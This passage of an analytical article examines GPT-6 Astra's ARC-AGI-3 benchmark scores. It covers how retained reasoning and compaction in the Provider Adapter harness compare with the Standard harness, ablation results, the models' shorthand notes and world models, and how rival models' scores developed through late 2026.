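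Many levels take longer than that. In the game vc33, people needed about 50 actions for the sixth level, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Even with the grid written as compactly as possible, a model that took as many actions would lose the start of the level before finishing it. It would also have lost the earlier levels, which introduce the rules that later levels combine.

The Standard harness and OpenAI's setup differ in what they do when the input reaches its token limit. The Standard harness's limit is about a fifth of Astra's own limit of 922,000 tokens, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two approaches, because OpenAI used a similarly small limit of 175,000 tokens in its July experiment.

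### Can the model find a lost fact again?

Losing old turns does little harm if the model can easily recover the information. Lencevicius tested this with artificial tasks in which a model sees a fact early on and needs it many steps later. In the main test, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, got all 200 tasks right with the full history. With only the recent turns, it got 15 right, slightly fewer than expected from guessing among the ten possible answers. But when the tasks let it look the fact up again, it did so and got all 200 right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, got none of the 200 right when it couldn't look the fact up and all of them right when it could.

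Inviting the model to take notes helped only somewhat, because a model has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. When Lencevicius added the sentence from ARC Prize's instructions, GPT-6 Luna's success rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of the tasks, but when they did, the model always used it.

ARC-AGI-3 falls somewhere between these two kinds of task. A model that has forgotten what an object does can often touch it again, but this takes extra actions, and RHAE squares the penalty for those. The model can't return to an earlier level to check what happened there. So forgetting can lower the score by making the model repeat experiments, or by leaving it stuck without a rule it discovered earlier.

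### A turn with Provider Adapter

On turn 9 of ls20, Astra again receives a grid, reasons in private and replies with an action. This time, the harness also keeps the reasoning and makes it available on turn 10. Astra can then continue its plan to touch the object once more and head for the door, even if it left the plan out of its reply.

OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes two ways to do this through the Responses API. In the simpler one, OpenAI stores each response on its servers, and the customer's software sends the previous response's ID with the next request. For customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with every later request. ARC Prize requires zero data retention for the Semi-Private games, so it almost certainly used the encrypted form.

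In both cases, the developer can't read the reasoning. The API returns at most a summary, although OpenAI charges for the full text as output. OpenAI also doesn't let customers pass reasoning from one model family to another, which it describes as a safeguard against distillation (training one model on the output of another). Because the reasoning is hidden, even ARC Prize couldn't see everything that Astra carried from turn to turn during its test.

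Compaction shortens the history when it passes a token threshold that the developer sets. According to OpenAI's guide, OpenAI's servers condense the earlier material into an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. Old grids can be lost this way too, but the model may keep what it learned from them.

According to an older version of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction kept the user's messages word for word and replaced only the model's replies, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning. Under that rule, compaction would free very little space if a harness sent the grids as user messages, because the grids are most of the text. Sending them as tool call results could avoid the problem.

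Here is how the two harnesses compare:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Recent grids and replies | Kept | Kept |
| Private reasoning from earlier turns | Discarded | Kept |
| When the history is too long | Drops the oldest turns | Condenses the history |
| Instruction inviting the model to take notes | Yes | No |

The last row works against Provider Adapter, if it matters at all. A model that keeps its reasoning has less need for notes.

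### OpenAI's July experiment

OpenAI first argued for these settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model. In a July 29, 2026 post, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote that the model's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled them. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games, yet the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

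OpenAI looked through Sol's attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each action but made little progress. The company attributed much of this to the harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game anew each time. Rolling truncation also removed its older moves. OpenAI added that truncation keeps the context window nearly full for much of the game, which can slightly impair a model's performance.

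Bigio and Sanders then built a version of the harness on the Responses API. They reported that with retained reasoning, Sol thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. They also replaced rolling truncation with compaction. In longer games, this helped Sol remember what it had learned.

With both changes, Sol's score on the Public set at max effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize, not OpenAI, produced the 13.3% figure. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

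The fall in output tokens supports OpenAI's diagnosis. Sol scored higher under the new settings while producing much less text, as one would expect if it had previously been solving the same problems over and over. If the settings had let it do more work, its output would probably have risen along with its score.

OpenAI published only the combined effect of retained reasoning and compaction. Its post describes compaction as a further improvement, so OpenAI may have tested retained reasoning alone, but it gave no score for that. Its setup may also have differed from ARC Prize's in other ways. OpenAI used the Responses API and advised developers against its older Chat Completions interface, and it didn't say whether it gave Sol exactly the same instructions as ARC Prize did.

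Chance could also have affected the size of the improvement, since the Public set has only 25 games. The difference between two single runs with these scores would have a standard deviation of at most about 12 percentage points, roughly half the 25-point gain. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, but the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 25 points.

### Tokens and speed in Astra's runs

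Astra's results in September followed the same pattern. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times faster with Provider Adapter, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

The 49% isn't directly comparable with the sixfold saving in July, because it covers all tokens, including the input, which is mostly grids, while OpenAI counted only output. A model produces output one token at a time and processes input much faster, so output usually takes most of the time. Provider Adapter used about half the tokens but only 27% of the time, which suggests that much of the saving came from shorter reasoning.

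Lencevicius saw a similar difference with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the Standard harness, the median request took 51 to 176 seconds depending on the game, compared with 9 to 32 seconds with Provider Adapter. These runs took place on different days, so busy servers could account for part of the difference.

Rolling truncation can also make each token more expensive, because the discount for recently processed input applies only if the beginning of the text stays the same. Once a harness starts dropping the oldest turns, the beginning keeps changing. In Lencevicius's artificial tasks, the discount applied to 94% of GPT-6 Luna's input with the full history and 48% with truncation. The truncated runs cost about three to four times as much, despite using 10% to 16% fewer tokens. This may be one reason Astra's Standard runs cost more, along with the extra turns.

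### What do the scores at different effort levels suggest?

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. With Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

OpenAI's diagnosis could explain this. A model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every turn, and more effort helps it do so correctly. More effort may also help it write better notes. A model that keeps its reasoning can work out a rule once and reuse it, so it needs less thought on later turns.

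With Provider Adapter, Astra's scores stayed flat across effort settings because it was already close to 100% at the lowest one. More reasoning could hardly raise the score, but it did lower the cost.

With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2% in the Standard harness. If Astra did no private reasoning in those runs, Provider Adapter had none to retain, so compaction or some smaller difference between the harnesses would have to account for nearly all of the 61.5-point gap.

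This argument depends on what the "none" setting did. OpenAI's customers can't use it, so they can't check whether the model still reasons in some hidden way, and ARC Prize hasn't explained what the setting changed.

The dip at low effort in the Standard harness is some evidence that discarding the reasoning also hurts scores, since Provider Adapter had no such dip. But each setting was run only once, and the Provider Adapter scores are too close to the maximum to reveal much.

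So Astra's own results suggest that both settings contributed, but don't show how much each one did. Measuring that would require an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time.

### An ablation with Gemini

Lencevicius carried out an ablation in October 2026, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Astra. Starting from the Standard harness, the study first replaced truncation with a summary written by the model. It then removed the invitation to take notes, and finally sent back the model's earlier reasoning, which produced the Provider Adapter harness:

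| When the history is too long | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarise | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarise | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarise (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising the old turns closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses without any retained reasoning. This fits the results of Astra's runs with effort set to "none". Scores rose on all four games, although on one only from 6.5% to 11.2%.

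The other rows suggest that notes and retained reasoning partly do the same job. The score fell by 27 points without the invitation to take notes, then recovered those points and gained a few more once the model got its reasoning back. Perhaps how the model's conclusions reach the next turn matters less than whether they do. Lencevicius didn't test notes and retained reasoning together, which would have helped to check this.

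The shares are very uncertain. Each score comes from a single run per game, and two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58.2% and 18.1%. Retained reasoning accounted for 57% of the gap in the main analysis, but only 35% if an earlier run of one game replaces its rerun. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because removing the invitation counts as a negative step.) Returning the reasoning changed nothing on two of the four games. Lencevicius also chose games on which Provider Adapter was already known to help a lot, and acknowledges all these problems in the paper.

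The study also looked at where in the games the difference arises, using ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini on all 25 public games:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2, completed out of those reached | 39 of 47 (83%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Level 4 and later, completed out of those reached | 15 of 26 (58%) | 63 of 75 (84%) |

The harnesses were 11 points apart on the early levels and 26 points apart on the later ones. One would expect the gap to grow if the Standard harness did harm mainly by losing history, since little has been lost by level 2. But later levels are also harder, and a model that has understood less would fall behind there anyway. Lencevicius warns that the numbers mostly reflect where each run stopped and can't distinguish a growing advantage from a constant one.

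### Does keeping old reasoning help in other tasks?

Studies of other tasks have found much smaller benefits from retained reasoning, and sometimes none. Most of them used Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen models. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested several Qwen models on conversations that required calling the right software functions. Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns improved their results by about 2% to 5%.

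*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) looked at whether agents keep following rules that change during a task. Reasoning about the current step helped far more than access to old reasoning. In longer tasks of sixteen turns, keeping all the old reasoning still reduced rule violations by 2.8 percentage points.

Keeping old reasoning can even make an agent perform worse. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), an agent worked on 80 tasks involving code, office documents, security and the web. Deleting all of its past reasoning raised its average score by about nine points and cut its input by more than 60%. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested a Qwen model in four kinds of dialogue, including asking for charity donations. When the model kept its past reasoning, its average results were worse in three of them and slightly better in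 the fourth.

These findings don't contradict the ones from ARC-AGI-3, because the tasks differ in where information is kept. A coding agent leaves the results of its thinking in files it can reopen. In a conversation, most of what matters is in the visible messages. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has no files, and the grid doesn't show what an object does or what the player has already tried. Any conclusions the model hasn't written in its notes may exist only in its private reasoning.

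For the same reason, the gap between Astra's two scores is a poor guide to how much these settings would matter on other tasks. Someone who uses Astra to edit a spreadsheet would probably notice a smaller difference, because the spreadsheet records most of the progress.

### Did Provider Adapter add ability or restore memory?

Customers who pay for Astra through the API can also use the features that Provider Adapter relies on, since The Next Web noted that these are documented and open to any developer. The same article said that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. That is close to one reading of the gap, in which Provider Adapter made Astra more capable than it is by itself.

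Provider Adapter doesn't give Astra any hints about the games or any tools for solving them. Everything Astra carries forward comes from the game or from its own work. But compaction also has the model go through a long history and pick out what matters. Under the Standard harness, this happens only if the model writes such a summary in a reply on its own. In the Gemini ablation, a step of this kind produced the largest gain. Whether that counts as extra ability or better memory depends partly on how those terms are defined.

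The other explanation is that the Standard harness takes away memory that the model was trained to use. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before they reply, with that reasoning kept in the conversation, and that ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A model trained like this has little need to repeat its conclusions in its visible replies. The drop in tokens, the faster play and the weak result at low effort all fit this explanation.

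The evidence supports the claim about memory better than the claim about training. Any player would do worse after losing its notes and plans, whatever its training. Google's model also had a large gap between its scores on the two harnesses, although Google may train its models in a similar way. OpenAI's API discarded reasoning from earlier turns by default for models released before GPT-5.6, so its customers had been using its models without this memory for some time. To test the effect of training, researchers would need to compare Astra with a similar model trained to rely on written notes, and no such comparison exists.

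The 62.7% is still meaningful despite the lost memory. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. Doing this well is a useful skill, and at max effort Astra did it well enough to earn most of the available points. The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model works out the games and how well it keeps notes. Note-keeping matters much less with Provider Adapter.

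Lost memory is the more convincing explanation for most of Astra's 37-point gap. Astra could solve nearly all of the games when it kept its earlier work, even at low effort, so it could evidently understand them. It is still unclear how much of the gap came from the discarded reasoning and how much from the dropped turns.

An ablation with Astra could settle that, and outsiders could run it on the public games. They would have to test at least four versions of the harness, covering every combination of retained reasoning on or off and compaction on or off, preferably with several runs of each. ARC Prize's two headline runs cost $342 to $475 per game. At that rate, running all four versions once on 25 games would cost between $34,000 and $48,000. Lencevicius spent about $508 on the Gemini runs.

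OpenAI's compaction would also make the two settings hard to separate, because the encrypted item it produces can contain reasoning from earlier turns. A run that used compaction with retained reasoning turned off might still carry some of that reasoning forward. A better test would have Astra write an ordinary text summary when the history gets too long, as Gemini did, so that the researchers could read exactly what it kept.

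## How did Astra play the games?

Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, using numbers for colours, coordinates for buttons and short commands for planned moves. After studying its replays, the ARC Prize Foundation concluded that Astra had turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". A world model is an account of how an environment works, which a player can use to predict what an action will do. A symbolic one consists of explicit items and rules.

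ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. This is the staff's impression from reading the notes, and the post gives no measurement.

### The notes from s5i5

ARC Prize's main example comes from the public game s5i5. Judging from the notes, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured bars by clicking buttons.

| Frame | Astra's note | Meaning |
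|---|---|---|
| 219 | `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, and the colour-8 bar points down. The colour-14 bar has length 1. |
| 219 | `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Lengthen the colour-8 bar to 3, then shorten the colour-10 bar to 2, then shorten the colour-8 bar to 1. |
| 235 | `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Click at column 39, row 4 to shorten the colour-9 bar. The other two buttons rotate the hub and lengthen the colour-14 bar. |

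ARC Prize explains most of this, but the meaning given here for the arrow is a guess. The pairs in brackets are positions on the grid. In ARC Prize's list of actions, a click takes an x and a y coordinate, each between 0 and 63.

With these notes, Astra can turn a plan directly into clicks. If each click changes a bar by one unit, it can lengthen the colour-14 bar from 1 to 3 by clicking twice at (59,11), without having to find the button again. In the second row, Astra also plans several steps ahead, since lengthening a bar to 3 and then shortening it to 1 would be pointless unless the step in between depended on the bar being long.

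Astra had reached level 8 by frame 219. Every action produces at least one frame, so it had taken at most about 219 actions. The human baselines for the whole game add up to 638 actions, according to *VISTA*.

A fourth note comes from the game wa30 and reads `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. `P` is the player's position, and `empty` means the player is carrying nothing. Another AI agent got stuck on the second level of this game because it thought it was pushing boxes. Astra recorded whether the player was carrying anything, which suggests that it understood the boxes differently.

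ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules, but the published fragments contain little that resembles a rule. They record positions, plans and controls. The closest thing to a rule is the list of buttons, which gives the effect of each click. None of the fragments describes what blocks a move or completes a level.

These notes probably come from the Standard harness, though the post doesn't specify. They follow an explanation that Astra chooses which notes to carry forward, which is how ARC Prize describes the Standard harness. Short notes suit that harness because Astra has to keep copying them forward.

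### What Astra did with programming tools

ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners. Astra built its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulated the game and searched for a route.

In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a program, `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` for the fighting rules and `patrol_solver.py` for the patrols. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with what happened in the game. In this case, Astra did express the game's rules explicitly in code. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers didn't have even a scratch pad.

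### Fewer moves than people

With Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's summary compares Astra with "the median tested human", but the baseline excludes people who gave up, so Astra beat a stronger group than the full set of people tested. The post doesn't give equivalent figures for the Standard harness.

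It also doesn't say which games the 96.0% covers. That figure can't be a share of the Public set's 183 levels, because 175 levels would be 95.6% and 176 would be 96.2%, so it probably includes the unpublished games.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to need more moves than people even in games they could solve. It says this is still true of brute-force methods, but that the leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. On this view, the hard part is finding the rules, and a model that fails to find them makes no progress, however well it can plan.

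Part of Astra's advantage may come from the way people play. ARC Prize's bonus rewarded testers for solving games, not for saving moves. People can often learn faster by trying a few keys than by thinking, whereas Astra can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. But OpenAI says ARC Prize doesn't tell models how it scores them, so Astra had no special incentive to save moves either.

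Other models have used similarly few actions with more elaborate harnesses. In *VISTA*'s tests, Claude Opus 5 used 57% fewer actions than the human baseline across the 25 public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol used 47% fewer. These figures are based on total actions across the public games, so they aren't directly comparable with Astra's average per level.

### How earlier models failed

Four months before Astra's release, ARC Prize studied why models did so badly. Its report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, covers 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the Semi-Private set. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

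The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the bucket by step 4, and had observed another action pouring the paint by step 6. It never connected these two effects, and it scored zero.

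Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data. GPT-5.5 took ls20, the game with the key and the door, for Breakout, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball". GPT-5.5 then spent its moves testing that theory, and it too scored zero.

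Sometimes a model cleared a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

According to ARC Prize, Opus settled on a theory quickly and kept to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 produced more theories, some of them right, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

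One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.5's traces don't come from the run that scored 0.43%. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in that run, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking, which may have changed how it played. ARC Prize also didn't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

### Which of these failures did Astra overcome?

With Provider Adapter, Astra seems to have overcome all these problems, at least well enough to finish the games. It almost certainly completed every level in the 99.9% run, which it couldn't have done if it had regularly failed to combine what it had learned or carried false theories from one level to the next. It may still have thought of Breakout now and then, but it can't have wasted many moves on such ideas.

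The Standard harness is a fairer comparison, since ARC Prize tested the two older models under roughly those conditions. Astra scored 62.7% there, up from less than 1%, but still lost many points. ARC Prize's May study looked mainly at failures, while its September post looks at Astra's successes. Astra's failures in the Standard harness could be milder forms of those in the May study, or they could simply come from poor note-taking. Anyone could investigate this by repeating the May study with Astra's replays of the public games.

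The harness may have caused some of the failures in May. ARC Prize's study prompted OpenAI's July experiment, and the lost reasoning that OpenAI blamed for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score could also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered. Lost memory is a less convincing explanation for cd82, because Opus made both discoveries within six steps, too early for the harness to have dropped any old turns. It also doesn't explain why a model would think of Breakout.

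*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that models fail because they misread the layout of a grid written as numbers and then build false theories on it. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions on the first level of ls20 without finishing it. When Banwait gave it a picture of the same grid, it needed only 12 to 24. However, Banwait ran only one trial of each condition, and his own game-playing agent did only slightly better with a geometric description of each frame (63.5%) than without one (59.4%).

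If Banwait is right, Astra's notes are also evidence of good perception. Astra identified the bars, measured them and located their buttons from text alone.

### What the replays and notes leave out

A replay contains the frames, the moves and the model's visible replies, but not the private reasoning that Astra kept with Provider Adapter. If the published notes come from the Standard harness, they show how Astra played when it had to write everything down. It didn't have to do that in the 99.9% run, so it may have kept track of the games differently.

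Correct moves don't prove that a model has the right theory either, as Opus showed on the first level of ka59. This is less of a concern with Astra, because a false theory is unlikely to keep producing correct moves through eight levels of s5i5.

It is also possible that the notes merely record conclusions that Astra reached by other means and would have acted on anyway. Some evidence against this comes from Lencevicius's memory tests, in which a related model, GPT-6 Luna, always used a fact if it was in its notes. Researchers could test Astra more directly by running it in the Standard harness and changing one of its notes, for example to give the wrong coordinates for the rotate button. If Astra then clicked in the wrong place, that would show it relied on the note.

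### Do the notes support symbolic world models?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought so. Neural networks, the technology behind models like Astra, store what they learn in vast numbers of numerical settings that people can't read directly. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade, often despite hostility, for AI that also builds explicit, symbolic models of the world. On launch day, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built such models in some of its most impressive work.

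He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he was disappointed that so little was known about how Astra works. He described the whole post as very tentative.

The closest thing to a reply comes from experiments with other models on the public games, and several of these experiments support Marcus's general point. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write the rules of each game as a Python program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's test, finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a similar method to get GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35%. They reran, at a higher effort setting, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which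 would have raised the score somewhat.

But these systems differ from a plain harness in many ways, so they don't show that the explicit rules made the difference. Rodionov (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* by comparing four versions of one agent. The simplest kept a text description of the game, and the next also had to maintain a working program. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better than that program version at both effort levels. The version that also simplified its program and checked it against every recorded observation came first throughout, though sometimes narrowly. Switching to a stronger model often mattered more than switching versions. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with the text version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

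*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a much smaller system. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses, and they scored 75.56 in ARC Prize's competition running on a single graphics processor. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices rather than any single component.

So a model benefits from an explicit account of the game, but a strong model can manage with a text description instead of a formal program. Whether this proves Marcus right depends on what he means by "symbolic". In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network and combined it with a neural one for ARC-AGI-2. The combination did better than either system alone. Astra, by contrast, wrote its shorthand the way it writes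 any other text, as far as outsiders can tell, and in the two headline harnesses it had no separate program to interpret the symbols. This is stronger evidence that symbolic models are useful than that developers have to build special machinery for them.

The results on robustness are mixed. With Provider Adapter, Astra scored almost perfectly on unpublished games at every effort level, so however it models them, its method works reliably on new games of this kind. In the Standard harness, where Astra depended much more on its written notes, its scores were far lower and less consistent. Marcus also expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are much simpler than such tasks because their goals are fixed and their rules never involve chance. A note like `rotate=(49,18)` is only useful if the button stays in the same place and always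 does the same thing.

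## How big was the jump over earlier models, and has it been matched since?

In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as much as the best earlier model and eight times as much as OpenAI's previous model. In October, a Google model with Provider Adapter came within three points of Astra's 99.9%. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra's Standard score by more than 18 points.

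### Scores from March to September

When ARC-AGI-3 came out on March 25, 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. The best score ARC Prize had verified was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. The table shows how scores changed over the next five months. All scores are for the Semi-Private set, and "Standard" includes ARC Prize's earlier official setup, which was very probably the same harness under another name.

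| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Best model at the test's launch | 0.51% | Standard |
| May 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |
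| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

Progress was slow until July. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5%, in a run costing about $10,000. ARC Prize thought Opus 4.8 did well on early levels and had started to treat the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures. ARC Prize still described the games as hard for AI when it awarded the competition's first milestone prize, for work up to June 30.

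Claude Opus 5 then almost quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's record within about two weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Anthropic didn't explain the improvement. The Decoder suggested the company might have used specially labelled data and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. The fairest comparison is with Astra's score at the same effort in the Standard harness, which was 54.8%. Opus 5 might have done better at max effort, as Astra did.

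ARC Prize has published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash in both harnesses, but its list of results gives only one score for the model, 35%, and doesn't identify the harness. For Astra, the list gives the Provider Adapter score, which is the higher of the two, so the 35% is probably Gemini's Provider Adapter score. In that case, Opus 5 held the Standard record until Astra took it.

The scoring formula also gives later levels more weight, so a model that improves steadily, one level at a time, will seem to progress slowly at first and then speed up suddenly around the middle of a game. Suppose a model plays a six-level game exactly as efficiently as the human baseline until it gets stuck. It scores 5% if it completes only the first level, 14% for two levels, 48% for four and 71% for five. Astra's Standard score was eight times Sol's, but Astra may have completed far fewer than eight times as many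 levels.

### Which comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair?

After the launch, Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web pointed out that Astra's score came from Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and admitted that its own launch coverage had compared the two without mentioning this.

With the same harness and max effort, Sol scored 7.78% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is eight times Sol's score and 55 percentage points higher. Astra's 99.9% score, which used a different harness, is thirteen times Sol's and 92 points higher.

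Even this comparison may flatter Astra a little, because Sol may have played without the instruction that invites models to take notes.

To complete the comparison, one would need a Provider Adapter score for Sol on the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have published one, since its list of results still gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The nearest substitute is the July experiment by OpenAI, which used similar settings on the public games:

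| Model | Standard | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Public set | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Semi-Private set | 7.78% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra, Semi-Private set | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's settings nearly tripled Sol's public score, adding 25 points. If they also nearly tripled its Semi-Private score, Sol would get about 22% on that set. If they added the same 25 points, it would get about 33%. These are rough guesses at the missing score, based on single runs and the assumption that OpenAI's setup worked like ARC Prize's, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

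The guesses help divide the 92-point increase between the model and the harness. Starting from Sol's 7.78%, switching to the new model adds 55 points, and then switching to Provider Adapter adds another 37. Switching the harness first adds only about 15 to 25 points, because Sol can't make as much use of it, and the new model then adds the remaining 67 to 77. The split depends on the order, but the new model accounts for more than half of the increase either way.

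### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Several systems had already scored close to 100% on the public games by the end of July. They appear in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts results from anyone with a general-purpose, reproducible system:

| System | Date in 2026 | Public set score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline1 (Rodionov) | July 15 | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict (Brown) | July 19 | 99.9% | $654 |
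| Tycho (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati) | July 29 | 100.0% | $2,986 |

All three wrap a commercial or open model in software designed for this kind of game. Retrodict, for example, records every frame and makes the model check each theory against that record before taking another action.

The developers reported these scores themselves, and ARC Prize says it can't verify them. Developers can also study the 25 public games and adjust their software until it handles all of them. Astra's 99.9% was new because ARC Prize measured it on unpublished games, with general features that OpenAI sells to all its API customers. But the community results suggest that models available in July could already work out most of the games when they had enough help with memory and planning.

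### Why did Claude Fable have no score at the launch?

The September comparison did not include Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, Anthropic's most capable generally available models. Willison noticed their absence on launch day. ARC Prize had been unable to test Fable 5 on terms it accepted.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep data from their use of the model. That would have left the benchmark's secret questions in Anthropic's hands. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

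ARC Prize asks every company for the same promise, and it had a good reason to refuse. If Anthropic had retained the data, ARC Prize could not have ruled out a leak when a later Claude model did well, even if Anthropic had done nothing improper.

Claude Opus 5 did not have this problem. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists "no data retention" among its features, which is probably why ARC Prize could test it in July. So on September 3, Anthropic's best official ARC-AGI-3 score was Opus 5's 30.16%, even though the company also sold Fable.

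ARC Prize's list of results now shows Fable 5 at 89.2% and Fable 5.1 at 90.0% on the older ARC-AGI-2, but it still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for either. ARC Prize may have considered the older questions less sensitive, or Anthropic may have changed its terms too late for a full test of these models. A missing score doesn't always mean there was a dispute, though, since the list also has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen or for many smaller models.

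Fable 5.2 was the first Fable model with an official ARC-AGI-3 score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on November 9. Under ARC Prize's rules, Anthropic must have agreed to zero data retention for this model, at least for the test.

### Has any model matched Astra since?

Several models have since matched Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% in late September, according to ARC Prize's list. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on October 13, less than six weeks after Astra's release. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%.

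The list doesn't name a harness for these scores either, but for three of the models, the Standard score is also known. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for the technology site Paktechstan, reported these scores from the results that the foundation released on December 4:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
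| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | 37.2 |
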